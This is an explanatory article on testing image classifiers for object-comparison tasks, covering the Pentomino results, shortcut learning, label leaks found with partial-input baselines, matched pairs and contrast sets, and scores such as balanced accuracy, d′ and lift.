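# Testing vision classifiers that must compare objects: shortcuts, label imbalance and failures of comparison

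## Why a classifier can be right without comparing anything

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are large sets of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using labelled pictures. The label usually names one thing, such as a cat or a fracture, but sometimes the right label depends on more than one thing. For example, a photograph and a caption that are each harmless can be insulting together, and a shadow on a scan may matter only because it is larger than it was last year.

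In comparison tasks like these, the label depends on a relation between objects, not on any one object. Researchers have mostly studied the simplest kind, the same-different task, in which the classifier must decide whether objects match under a stated rule. Such a classifier is hard to test because it can score well without comparing the objects. It may use the background, some overall property of the image, or the fact that one label is more common than the other.

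Doing the task properly takes two stages. In the perception stage, the program extracts each object's properties, such as shape and colour. In the comparison stage, it relates those properties to each other. These stages describe the computation and need not correspond to separate parts of the program. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) looked for the two stages in vision transformers, which are networks that cut an image into patches and pass information between them. They trained several to judge whether two coloured shapes matched, then traced which patches exchanged information at each layer. In a transformer that had earlier learned to match pictures with captions (a method called CLIP), roughly the first half of the layers mostly moved information within each object, and later layers moved it between objects. A transformer that started from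 random values showed no such order. Some networks therefore have the two stages, but a tester should not assume that others do.

### The Pentomino task

The best-known early case of learning programs failing at a same-different task comes from *Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016). Gülçehre and Bengio wrote a program that generates black-and-white images of 64×64 pixels, each containing three pentominoes (shapes made of five squares joined at the edges). The program first picks a label at random, either 1 (all three pentominoes have the same shape) or 0 (they do not). It then chooses pentominoes that fit the label from ten shape classes, some of which are mirror images of others. It rotates each pentomino by a random multiple of 90 degrees, draws it at single or double size, and places the three in separate cells of an 8×8 grid. Size and rotation do not affect the label. With four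 rotations and two sizes, each shape can appear in eight ways, so an occupied cell can hold any of 80 patterns.

Very little in these images could help a classifier find the label without comparing the sprites. The background is blank and the sprites never overlap. Looking at one sprite doesn't help, because every shape appears under both labels, and the amount of white should not help either, since every pentomino has five squares.

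Gülçehre and Bengio also tested the two stages separately. To test comparison alone, they gave a small network a code for the shape in each cell instead of the picture, and it reached zero error on both training and test data after very few passes. They tested perception by training a network to name the shape in a single cell, which it learned perfectly in one pass through 40,000 images. Although each stage was easy to learn alone, most of the learners they tried failed to learn the whole task when their only training signal was one yes-or-no label per image.

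The table gives a selection of Gülçehre and Bengio's results with 80,000 training images. Guessing produces an error of about 50%.

| Learner | Training error (%) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (LeNet-5) | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| Fully connected network | 27.2 | 50.1 |
| Decision tree | 6.9 | 49.9 |
| Convolutional network with maxout units | 0.0 | 44.6 |
| Network with Lp units | 0.4 | 31.85 |
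| Two-stage network, no shape labels | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Larger two-stage network, no shape labels | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Two-stage network, with shape labels | 0 | 0.01 |

Maxout and Lp units are two less common kinds of artificial neuron. The two-stage network applies one small network to every cell, producing 11 numbers per cell, and a second network takes the results from all 64 cells as input. "With shape labels" means that the small network also received the correct shape for each cell during training. According to the paper's abstract, generic learners perform at chance. This is true of most of them, but the network with Lp units did clearly better.

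Even the network that had shape labels had an error rate of 30.7% when trained on 20,000 images, but this fell to 3.1% with 40,000. Gülçehre and Bengio trained the ordinary fully connected network on up to 320,000 images, and the extra data did not help. They concluded that the problem was largely optimisation, because good settings of the network exist but training rarely finds them. In an experiment that supports this, they gave the two-stage network shape labels for one pass through the training images, then continued training with only the yes-or-no answer. By the eighteenth pass it made no errors on training or test images.

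Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, returned to the task with a fully connected network of five small layers and no shape labels. They used training techniques that had become routine: batch normalisation (rescaling the signals between layers), a smoother type of artificial neuron, the Adam method for choosing step sizes, and better starting values. The network reached 1% error with 80,000 training images, and they report solving the task completely with 486,000. They compare their 1% with 6.7%, which they call the earlier work's best result. The earlier network trained with shape labels did better than both, but it had the help of those labels. Their network is perhaps not entirely generic, since its middle layer of 12 units looks a lot like the narrow 11-number layer in the older design. They also re-ran a version of the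 older network and found that it made progress if training went on for more than 1,000 passes, so some of the original failure may have come from stopping early.

Not every modern network succeeded. In *Modularity Matters*, Jo, Verma and Bengio (2018) coloured the sprites at random and trained standard convolutional networks on 20,000 images. Networks with between 370,000 and 20 million parameters (adjustable numbers) all had test errors of 30 to 35%. A network with 193,000 parameters that mixes the outputs of several specialised sub-networks had an error of 0.88%. On a companion task about pairs of handwritten digits, the smallest of the standard residual networks averaged 31% error over five random starting points, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. This spread suggests that some runs solved the task and others learned almost nothing.

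A failed training run is evidence about one network, one training recipe, one quantity of data and sometimes one random seed. It does not show that the task is unlearnable. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, have since trained a plain fully connected network on a Pentomino task without shape labels and without first training it on easier problems. The network succeeds on shapes absent from its training. Its success depended on a setting they call richness, which governs how far training changes the network's internal representations. Their puzzle has two sprites instead of three, so it does not exactly repeat the earlier test.

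The test on new shapes matters because the earlier Pentomino scores do not cover them. Gülçehre and Bengio generated their training and test images with the same program, using the same ten shapes. An error of 1% on such a test does not show how the network would handle an eleventh shape.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on ordinary test data but is not the rule the designer intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard small example, a three-layer network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted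 category, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape.

The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, the researchers' plain-language version, says that position and shape are both valid solutions to the problem they set, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer either. A third rule, counting white pixels, would also work because the moons were smaller than the stars. People find the result surprising because shape seems the obvious thing to use.

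An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training images, so it contains the same coincidences. If two rules give different answers on a share *p* of the images from that source, their accuracies can differ by at most *p*. For stars and moons, *p* is zero because position and shape agree on every picture, so both rules score 100% however many test pictures are added. In real data, the rules usually disagree on some images, but the shortcut can still be hard to detect. If they disagree on 1% of images, a test set of 1,000 contains about ten that could expose the shortcut, and getting all ten wrong lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

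Stars and moons involve only one object at a time, but the same thing can happen when the task is to compare objects. A simplified problem in Tong and Pehlevan shows exactly how. Each object is replaced by a list of random numbers centred on zero. A "same" example contains one list twice, and a "different" example contains two independent lists. Let *s* be the total of the first list and *t* the total of the second.

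One way to compare *s* and *t* is to answer "same" when |*s* + *t*| is larger than *ρ*|*s* − *t*|, for some large number *ρ*. If the lists are identical, *s* − *t* is zero and the rule is always right. Tong and Pehlevan show that if the lists are independent, the rule is right with probability (2/π) arctan *ρ*, which is about 94% for *ρ* = 10 and over 99% for *ρ* = 100.

Another rule ignores the difference and uses only the grand total *s* + *t*. Two copies of the same list reinforce each other, so the variance of the grand total is twice as large for "same" examples as for "different" ones. Answering "same" whenever the total is far from zero therefore beats guessing. For normally distributed numbers, the best cut-off gives about 58% accuracy without comparing the lists. This cue is weak, but a network can combine many such cues. Tong and Pehlevan prove that a network can reach a low error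 on this task if it is trained on enough different lists, even when its internal representations barely change in training and it therefore cannot build dedicated comparing units.

Multiplying every number in the test examples by ten doesn't change the comparing rule's answers, because both sides of its inequality grow by the same factor. But it puts nearly every total far from zero, so the grand-total rule answers "same" almost every time and its accuracy drops to about 50%.

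That last step is an out-of-distribution test, in which the tester deliberately draws the test images from a different source than the training images. An in-distribution test uses images from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues abbreviate these as o.o.d. and i.i.d. A useful out-of-distribution test must keep the intended answer well defined, which is why they dismiss testing on white noise. It must also change something the suspected shortcut depends on. Randomising the size of the stars and moons would expose a classifier that counts white pixels, but not one that uses position.

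### Three ways to fail

A classifier that does not do a comparison task as intended may have learned nothing useful, a shortcut, or a comparison that works only for familiar objects. These three problems have different signs and different remedies.

A classifier that has learned nothing scores near chance on an in-distribution test, so this failure is easy to detect when the labels are balanced. Training error distinguishes two forms of it. In Gülçehre and Bengio's experiments, the LeNet-5 network misclassified 50.2% of its training images, so it had learned nothing even from those. The decision tree misclassified only 6.9% of the training images but still scored at chance on new ones because it had memorised the training set.

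A classifier with a shortcut scores well in-distribution and fails when the tester breaks the cue, as with the stars and moons.

The third failure is easier to overlook because the classifier does relate the objects to each other. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) further trained a CLIP vision transformer to judge whether two photographed objects were identical. Its median accuracy was 100% on photographs of objects it had never seen and 99.8% on coloured, textured shapes, but 68.0% on handwritten characters and 50.0% on outline squiggles. A badly placed cut-off between the two answers caused only part of the drop. Their other experiments suggest that the transformer struggled with squiggles because vision transformers tended to compare colour or texture when they could, and squiggles have neither. When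 they trained the same kind of transformer on squiggles instead, it scored at least 96.7% on all the other sets.

A comparison stage could store facts about particular objects, such as that this pattern goes with that one, or it could register only whether two objects agree on each property. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a network wired to do the second, with each comparing unit reading the same position in the codes for two objects. A new object produces an unfamiliar code, but the pattern of agreement and disagreement is still familiar, and accuracy fell only slightly even when the network was trained on extremely few objects. The transformers in the same experiments had no such wiring and needed rich training data to learn the rules.

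The meaning of "in-distribution" varies between studies. Tartaglini and colleagues used it for new objects of a familiar kind, while the Pentomino test sets reused the shapes from training. A tester who reports an in-distribution score should therefore state whether the objects were new. Out-of-distribution tests need the same care, because changing the cue while keeping the objects familiar can reveal a shortcut, whereas detecting a comparison that works only on familiar objects requires changing only the objects.

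## Writing down the rule and building the test images

To test a classifier on a comparison task, a tester needs images whose correct labels follow from a written rule. Only the relation named in the rule should help predict the label, and anything else that helps is a leak. The tester states the rule, lists everything that may vary from image to image, and decides which of those things must be independent of the label. The tester then makes or collects the images and uses simple models to look for leaks.

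Suppose a warehouse camera photographs packages that each carry two hazard symbols side by side, and a classifier must decide whether the symbols match. There are six possible symbols, including a flame and a skull.

### Stating the rule

In the strictest sense, two objects are the same if they match pixel for pixel. Tartaglini and colleagues used this meaning for their main image sets, though they noted that two different photographs of one parrot species could also count as the same. Under a looser rule, two objects are the same if they are of the same type. The Pentomino task uses this kind of rule, as does All-Pairs, a harder task that Ramapuram and Webb built as its successor. An All-Pairs image contains an even number of small symbols at varying angles and sizes, and its label is "true" if all the symbols can be divided into pairs of the same type.

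A rule can also be that two pictures match only if they show the same individual object. Marsili, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Same or Not?*, used this rule for TWIN, a set of 561,000 questions about pairs of pictures of household goods. Two vacuum cleaners of the same brand and colour do not match if their dustbins have different shapes. However, the photographs come from Amazon reviews, and customers who review the same product usually own separate copies of it, so the labels may be closer to "same product" than to "same individual".

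For the packages, the pixel rule is useless because two printed flames never have identical pixels in real photographs. The individual rule makes no sense for two separate stickers. The answer must therefore be "same" if both symbols are of the same type, regardless of size, rotation, print colour or wear.

Mentioning colour explicitly in the rule helps because a looser rule can leave it unclear how to label partial matches. In one of Tartaglini and colleagues' image sets, the objects in a "same" image had identical shape, texture and colour, while the objects in a "different" image differed in all three. A classifier that compared only colour would have been right on every training image. To find out what their classifiers had learned, they made eight test sets covering every combination of matching and differing shape, texture and colour. A CLIP vision transformer trained on these coloured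 shapes answered "same" for 89% of the pairs that shared colour and texture but not shape. They intended "same" to mean "exactly the same", so these answers were wrong, but no training image had shown a partial match labelled "different".

### Listing what may vary

*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) shows how explicit the list can be. Its program draws one object per image and controls six properties separately: position, hue, lightness, size, shape and texture. Each property has four to ten classes, which gives 54,000 combinations. Images also vary within a class, so "red" covers a range of tones. The program can also tie two properties together. For example, it can show the digit 2 only in blue during training, so that the tester can then see how the network handles a red 2.

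For the packages, the list would include the two symbol types, each symbol's position, size, rotation, colour and wear, the package surface, the lighting and the camera. Only the relation between the two types may depend on the label. Everything else, including other relations between the symbols, should be equally common under both labels. Suppose a program makes "same" images by drawing one symbol and copying it, but draws the two symbols in "different" images separately. The symbols in a "same" image then always share their rotation and wear, so a classifier could compare rotation instead of type. It is safer to pick the label first, then the two types, and to set everything else with code that has no access to the label.

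### Choosing the pairs

Suppose half the images are labelled "same" and half "different". For a "same" image, the program picks one of the six symbols with equal probability and uses it twice. For a "different" image, it picks one of the 30 ordered pairs with equal probability (six choices for the left symbol times five for the right). A flame then appears on the left in 1/6 of the "same" images and in 5/30, or 1/6, of the "different" ones. This is true of every symbol on either side, so one symbol alone does not help predict the label.

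The pairs have to be ordered. If the programmer lists the 15 unordered pairs and always puts the lower-numbered symbol on the left, symbol 6 never appears on the left of a "different" image. A classifier could then use only the left symbol, answering "same" for symbols 4, 5 and 6 and "different" for the rest. It would be right on half of the "same" images and 12 of the 15 "different" pairs, giving a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on each label) of 65%.

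Published tests contain cruder versions of this fault. CV-Bench, a set of questions about images, includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involved them, while a bookcase was never the closer object in the 42 questions that involved one.

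Even when each symbol is balanced, a pair's total ink can reveal the label. Suppose symbol 1 uses 1 unit of ink, symbol 2 uses 2, and so on up to 6 units for symbol 6. The table counts the pairs with each ink total.

| Total ink | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same" pairs (6) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Different" pairs (30) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

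Without comparing anything, a classifier could answer "same" whenever the total is at most 4 or at least 10. It would be right on 4 of the 6 "same" pairs and 22 of the 30 "different" pairs, a balanced accuracy of 70%. The grand-total rule in Tong and Pehlevan's simplified problem works for the same reason. Answering "same" for every even total would be right on all 6 "same" pairs and 18 of the 30 "different" pairs, a balanced accuracy of 80%, although uneven lighting or worn print would make the exact totals it needs harder to measure.

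Changing how often each "different" pair appears cannot fully remove the leak, because totals of 2 and 12 occur only when the symbols match. Redrawing the symbols with equal ink removes it. If the symbols also vary in size, the total will vary, but equally under both labels as long as the program chooses each size independently.

Other quantities that add up across symbols, such as outline length or number of corners, can leak in the same way. No tester can equalise all of them, and doing so may not be desirable, because a network that adds up enough properties can work out which symbols are present and therefore whether they match. That is arguably another way of doing the comparison. Ramapuram and Webb's own network for All-Pairs measures how strongly each part of the image resembles each of several learned types, then sums the results over the image. It reached 100% accuracy on images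 with eight symbols of four possible types.

### Generated images and photographs

A program that draws the images gives the tester this kind of control, correct labels and as many images as needed. The tester can also easily check that the objects are distinguishable. Ramapuram and Webb trained a small network to tell their 18 symbols apart, and it made no errors on test images. A practised person made one mistake per 100 images on the full task.

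Results on generated images are weaker evidence of how a classifier will handle real ones. Eulig and colleagues admit that good results on their benchmark do not prove that a network generalises to real-world data.

Photographs include the glare, creases and odd angles missing from images drawn by a program, but the tester has much less control over which properties occur together. Restoring the balance afterwards takes a lot of extra data or labour. According to *NaturalBench* (2024), the makers of GQA, a large set of questions about photographs, discarded over 90% of what they had collected to even out the answers. For another set, VQAv2, paid workers looked through up to 24 similar images to find one that changed the answer to a question.

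Marsili and colleagues also had people check the photographs and pick non-matching objects that look alike (hard negatives). To save labour, they added 5,288 generated pictures that resemble a real object but differ in the details, for use in non-matching pairs. If the image generator leaves a visible trace, a classifier could learn to answer "different" whenever it detects that trace, instead of comparing the objects.

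Tartaglini and colleagues used Blender, a 3D modelling program, to render pairs of objects on a table, drawn from a set of 16. They made 1,024 images, using eight random arrangements and four camera angles for each pair. Every object appeared equally often. They also rotated each object at random, so no two objects matched pixel for pixel.

For the packages, the tester could print the symbols, stick them on real boxes according to the balanced list of pairs, and photograph the boxes. This lets the tester control the pairs while using a real camera. The "same" and "different" boxes should go past the camera in random order, or a change in daylight could leak the label. Replacing the background is a separate test for a later stage.

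### Looking for leaks with simple models

A leak is a pattern across many images, so people rarely notice it by looking at images one at a time. A partial-input baseline, a model that sees only part of each input, is a better check. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) give the steps in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The tester chooses a part of the input, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and scores it on the reduced test set. If the model beats chance, that part helps predict the label.

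For the packages, one baseline would use only the left symbol and another only the right. Others would use crude statistics such as total ink or average brightness. All of them should score about 50%.

The type of model matters too. Logistic regression on total ink can only fit a steady rise or fall in the probability of "same" as ink increases. It would detect no pattern in the unequal-ink images because the average total is 7 under both labels. A decision tree can split the range into several pieces, so it could detect the 70% rule.

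In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) used a restricted model to find a leak in their own generated images. The task was to decide whether an image contained a closed outline, which seems to require a view of the whole outline, although it is not a comparison task. To keep the two classes similar, they put a main outline, either closed or open, in every image and added distracting lines. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 99.95%. They then trained a network that could use only local patches of 33×33 pixels, and it still reached close to 90%. The distracting lines had only long segments, so a short segment with a loose end had to belong to an open outline.

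Many published tests come without a training set. For these, Brown and colleagues recommend training on the test set itself. The tester splits the questions into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them without the images, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used for scoring. Brown and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2-7B this way, which raised its score by 13.1 points on CV-Bench and by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms.

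Testing with an untrained model can fail to reveal such leaks. On multiple-choice questions, the untrained Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench and 24.2 on MMStar, a benchmark whose makers selected questions that need the image. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

It is still worth running a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, on the questions without their images. *DatBench* (2026) describes running 27 models this way and removing the questions they could answer. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% on 522 visual tasks without the media and 53.6% with them. Repeated attempts helped to distinguish tasks that could be answered without the media from lucky guesses. Without the media, the model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 tasks all three times.

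A tester who finds a leak in generated images can correct the program. With collected images, the usual remedy is to remove the worst items, and the effect needs to be compared with that of removing the same share at random. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the VSI-Bench questions. For a model they had trained on similar questions, the gap between its scores with and without the video widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random removal left the gap at 12.4 points on average.

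Images can leak the label even when a baseline scores at chance. Feng and colleagues show this with pairs of sentences, where a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They added a code word to each sentence so that the two words together give away the label but neither does alone. A model that sees both sentences can get every answer from the code words, but a baseline that sees only one stays at chance. Total ink is the same kind of leak because it gives away the label only when the ink of both symbols is added together.

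They also found a natural example in SNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, a word a person would find useless, raised the score to 74.6%.

A baseline that beats chance shows that a classifier could use the leak, but not that it does. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took 600 examples that simple models had labelled correctly, mostly from SNLI-style data with known leaks. They kept the leaky part and edited the rest so that the correct label changed. A model trained on the full, leaky data had mostly learned to use the whole input. It labelled 75 to 90% of the edited examples correctly for every type of edit except one, where its accuracy was 42%.

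Funke and colleagues found similar evidence with their outlines. When the distracting lines included shorter segments, the patch-based network failed but ResNet-50 did not, so ResNet-50 probably did not depend much on loose ends. Its accuracy fell to near chance when they changed the colour of the lines, so it had not learned to recognise closed outlines in general either.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two test inputs that differ in one element and have opposite correct labels. For example, one package image might show two flames and its partner a flame and a skull, with the left flame, the box and the lighting unchanged. In tests of content filters, the harmless partner is called a benign confounder. Pair accuracy is the share of matched pairs in which the classifier labels both inputs correctly.

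A classifier that always answers "same" gets 50% ordinary accuracy on these images but 0% pair accuracy, because it is wrong on one member of every pair. Guessing by coin toss gives 25% pair accuracy. *VLM2-Bench* (2025) gives the same figure for its pairs, each made up of a true and a false statement about the same images. A classifier that ignores the right-hand symbol in effect receives the same input twice, so its pair accuracy is 0% if it always gives the same answer to the same input. If it instead answers "same" at random with probability *p*, its pair accuracy is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

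Pair accuracy does not expose every shortcut, so the symbols need balancing even when the test uses matched pairs. If the symbols have unequal ink, replacing a flame with a skull also changes the total ink. There are 30 ways to start with two identical symbols and change the right-hand one, and the 70% ink rule gets both images right in 14 of them, a pair accuracy of 47%, which is well above chance. If the symbols have equal ink, the total is the same in both images and the rule scores 0%.

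Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extend the idea from pairs to groups. A contrast set is a group of inputs that are all close to one original test example and usually have a different correct label from it. Gardner and colleagues recommend that people who know the task well make the changes by hand, without watching a model's answers, because watching them would tailor the set to that model's weaknesses. A model counts as consistent on a set only if it is right on every member, including the original.

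One of Gardner and colleagues' ten examples, NLVR2, involves comparing photographs. A model sees two photographs and a sentence, such as a claim that the left image contains twice as many dogs as the right, and must decide whether the sentence is true. Gardner and colleagues changed the sentence or replaced one photograph. A network called LXMERT scored 76.4% on the original test set and 61.1% on the 994 changed examples, and it got every example right in 30.1% of the 479 sets. The last figure is low partly because a set has about three members on average, and random guessing would get all three right only one time in eight.

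The changed examples might be harder than the originals. The researchers checked this by testing themselves on four of the ten datasets, and they scored at most seven points lower on the changed examples, but the four did not include NLVR2. They also note that contrast sets can only reveal failures, not rule them out, because nobody can write down every input close to the original.

Matched pairs of photographs take more work, because the tester usually has to find a second photograph that changes the answer. *NaturalBench* started with pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP and a similar model confused with each other. ChatGPT then wrote questions with different answers for the two captions, and people checked the results. Each item has two photographs and two questions, with the answers alternating. GPT-3.5, which saw only the text, stayed at chance even after training on half of the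 items, whereas similar training on six earlier benchmarks took it well above chance. However, the two photographs differ in many ways besides the one in the question, so a correct pair of answers does not show which difference the model used.

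## Checking for label imbalance and choosing the score

A test score is hard to interpret unless you know what a classifier could score without looking at the images. The simplest comparison is with the constant-answer baseline, the score of a classifier that always gives the same label. Its accuracy equals the share of test images with that label. In comparison tasks, always answering "no match" is often far more than 50% accurate, because most pairs of things do not match.

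### How the labels become uneven

Suppose a program draws the two hazard symbols on each package independently from six equally common symbols. Six of the 36 possible pairs match, so a classifier that always answers "different" is right 83.3% of the time. With *k* equally common symbols, this baseline is 1 − 1/*k*, so adding symbols to make the test more varied also raises the baseline, to 95% with 20 symbols. Adding objects raises it faster. Three pentominoes drawn independently from ten equally common shapes would all match in only one image in 100. Picking the label before drawing the objects avoids this imbalance.

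Some researchers keep the labels uneven on purpose. *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (2026) describes a test of whether two video frames show the same step in assembling a product, with four non-matching pairs for every matching one. A model that always answers "different" would be 80% accurate. Uneven labels do no harm if researchers report this baseline beside the score. Without it, an accuracy of 82% would look like a success.

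### What each score leaves out

Take "same" as the positive label. Sensitivity is the share of "same" images that the classifier labels "same", and specificity is the share of "different" images that it labels "different". Prevalence, written π, is the share of all images that are positive. Then:

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

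A package classifier with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95% would miss most of the matches. Its accuracy on independently drawn symbols would still be 85.8%, only 2.5 points above always answering "no match". Its balanced accuracy would be 67.5%, compared with 50% for any constant answer, whatever the prevalence of matches.

*Restoring balance* (2024) gives a theoretical version of the same problem. When the test set has the same uneven labels as the training set, accuracy is highest for heavily imbalanced data, even though the model is no better than random on the rarer label. The paper mostly uses balanced accuracy for this reason. However, *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) lists balanced accuracy among the alternatives that did not appear in its data.

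Balanced accuracy doesn't show how errors are split between the labels, since 67.5% could also come from a classifier that is right on 67.5% of the examples with each label. A tester should therefore report sensitivity and specificity as well. When the answers are yes or no, it also helps to count them. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) takes the yes-rate, the share of all responses that are "yes", and subtracts the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". A large difference shows that the classifier favors one answer, even before anyone checks which responses were right.

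AUROC applies to classifiers that produce a number, such as an estimated probability of "same". It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher number than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off that turns numbers into labels. If a classifier gives every "same" image 0.4 and every "different" image 0.1, its AUROC is 1, but with the usual cut-off of 0.5 it labels every image "different". AUROC is therefore useful for finding out whether a bad cut-off caused low accuracy, but it can't show that the deployed classifier works.

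A vision-language model often gives only "yes" or "no", so there is no number to rank. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, borrowed a measure from signal detection theory that separates the ability to tell the labels apart from a preference for one answer. Let *H* be the yes-rate on "same" pairs and *F* the yes-rate on "different" pairs. Then:

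*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.841) is 1 and *z*(0.977) is 2. A *d′* of zero means the model cannot discriminate, and a negative *c* means it leans towards "yes". A model with *H* = 69.1% and *F* = 30.9% has a *d′* of 1 and no leaning. A model with *H* = 97.7% and *F* = 84.1% also has a *d′* of 1, but its accuracy on balanced pairs is 57% instead of 69%, only because it leans too far towards "yes".

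Rayeed and colleagues found a case like this when they asked 18 models whether two photographs showed the same individual animal. When the photographs were paired without regard to appearance, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B had similar *d′* values (0.66 and 0.70) but accuracies of 55.9% and 63.6%. The formula for *d′* assumes that the evidence inside the model follows two normal curves of equal width, so *d′* should accompany the raw rates, not replace them.

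Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among groups of images that share a label and a suspected cue. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, each group combines a type of bird with a type of background. Worst-group accuracy reveals failures that an average hides, but only for cues the tester thought to list. It is also noisy when groups are small. If ten groups of 30 images all have a true accuracy of 90%, the lowest measured score will typically be about 80%.

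### TWIN and FGVQA

TWIN, Marsili and colleagues' set of questions about household goods, has 123,000 matching pairs and 438,000 non-matching ones, so always answering "no" is right 78% of the time. Random pairing would have made the imbalance far worse. TWIN covers 1,836 objects, and if each had equally many photographs, only about one random pair in 1,836 would match.

Marsili and colleagues trained models on TWIN by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the raw pairs, a model that always answered "no" would get 78% of the possible reward without comparing anything. They balanced the two labels within each batch of 480 questions, which lowered that share to 50%.

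They also had to make the non-matching pairs difficult, because telling a mug from a fan requires little comparison. For each object, they used CLIP to measure how closely its photographs resembled those of every other object, and shortlisted the most similar ones. The shortlist's length was random, between one and two times the number of photographs of the object. Human annotators then dropped the pairs they found too easy. Amazon often lists one product several times, so two photographs of the same product could have been labelled "different". To prevent this, the annotators checked suspiciously similar listings and merged duplicates.

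Marsili and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B on two versions of a 250,000-pair subset, one with hard negatives and one with random negatives. The average test score was 63.1% with hard negatives and 58.6% with random ones. But random negatives did better on photographs of landmarks (57.9% against 54.9%) and slightly better on birds.

The test scores come from FGVQA, a companion set of 12,000 questions from six sources: household goods, shop products, landmarks, artworks, birds, and a mixture of animals and plants. Each source supplies 1,000 pair questions, half with the answer "yes", and 1,000 counting questions about how many of three candidate images match a reference image. The counting answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally common. Giving the same answer to every question of a type therefore scores 50% on pairs, 25% on counting and 37.5% overall.

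*LocalAgent* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results. It trains Qwen3-VL-4B to pick out suspicious regions in two images and, when the model is uncertain, to send them to separate image-matching programs. The table combines both sets of results. Its last column gives lift, a correction from Rayeed and colleagues. For a score *S* and a baseline *φ*, lift is (*S* − *φ*)/(1 − *φ*), the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that the model has closed.

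| Model | Pairs (%) | Counting (%) | Overall (%) | Lift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 50.0 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 0 |
| PerceptionLM 3B | 50.0 | 25.5 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 74.1 | 31.9 | 53.0 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, trained on TWIN | 86.7 | 47.2 | 67.0 | 47 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.8 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 57 |
| LocalAgent | 87.6 | 73.9 | 80.7 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 91.1 | 81.1 | 86.1 | 78 |

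PerceptionLM's 37.8% is what a constant answer or blind guessing would produce, though a reader who didn't know the baseline might take it for partial success. When Marsili and colleagues showed the untrained Qwen2.5-VL two worked examples before each question, its overall score fell from 53.0% to 39.5%, almost to the baseline. They report that it sometimes seemed to confuse the order of the images or ignore the examples.

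The untrained Qwen2.5-VL scores well above the baseline overall, but nearly all of the margin comes from the pair questions. If it answered each counting question by making three separate pair judgements, each with a 74% chance of being right and with errors equally likely in both directions, it would count correctly about 46% of the time, allowing for errors that cancel. Its actual accuracy was 32%. The same calculation gives 67% after training, against an actual 47%, and 76% for GPT-4o, against an actual 81%. Treating the judgements as independent is crude, but Qwen2.5-VL probably has some difficulty with the longer question beyond its errors on pairs.

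Averages over the six sources also hide differences between them. Qwen3-VL-4B scored about 89% on pairs of household goods but 50.9% on pairs of landmarks. With 1,000 questions, 50.9% is indistinguishable from the score for always giving the same answer. The model could evidently match landmarks to some extent, because it got 60.1% of the landmark counting questions right. It most likely gave the same answer to almost every landmark pair, though only its yes-rate could confirm this. LocalAgent had a higher average than the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B but a lower total on household goods, 74.5% compared with 82.9%.

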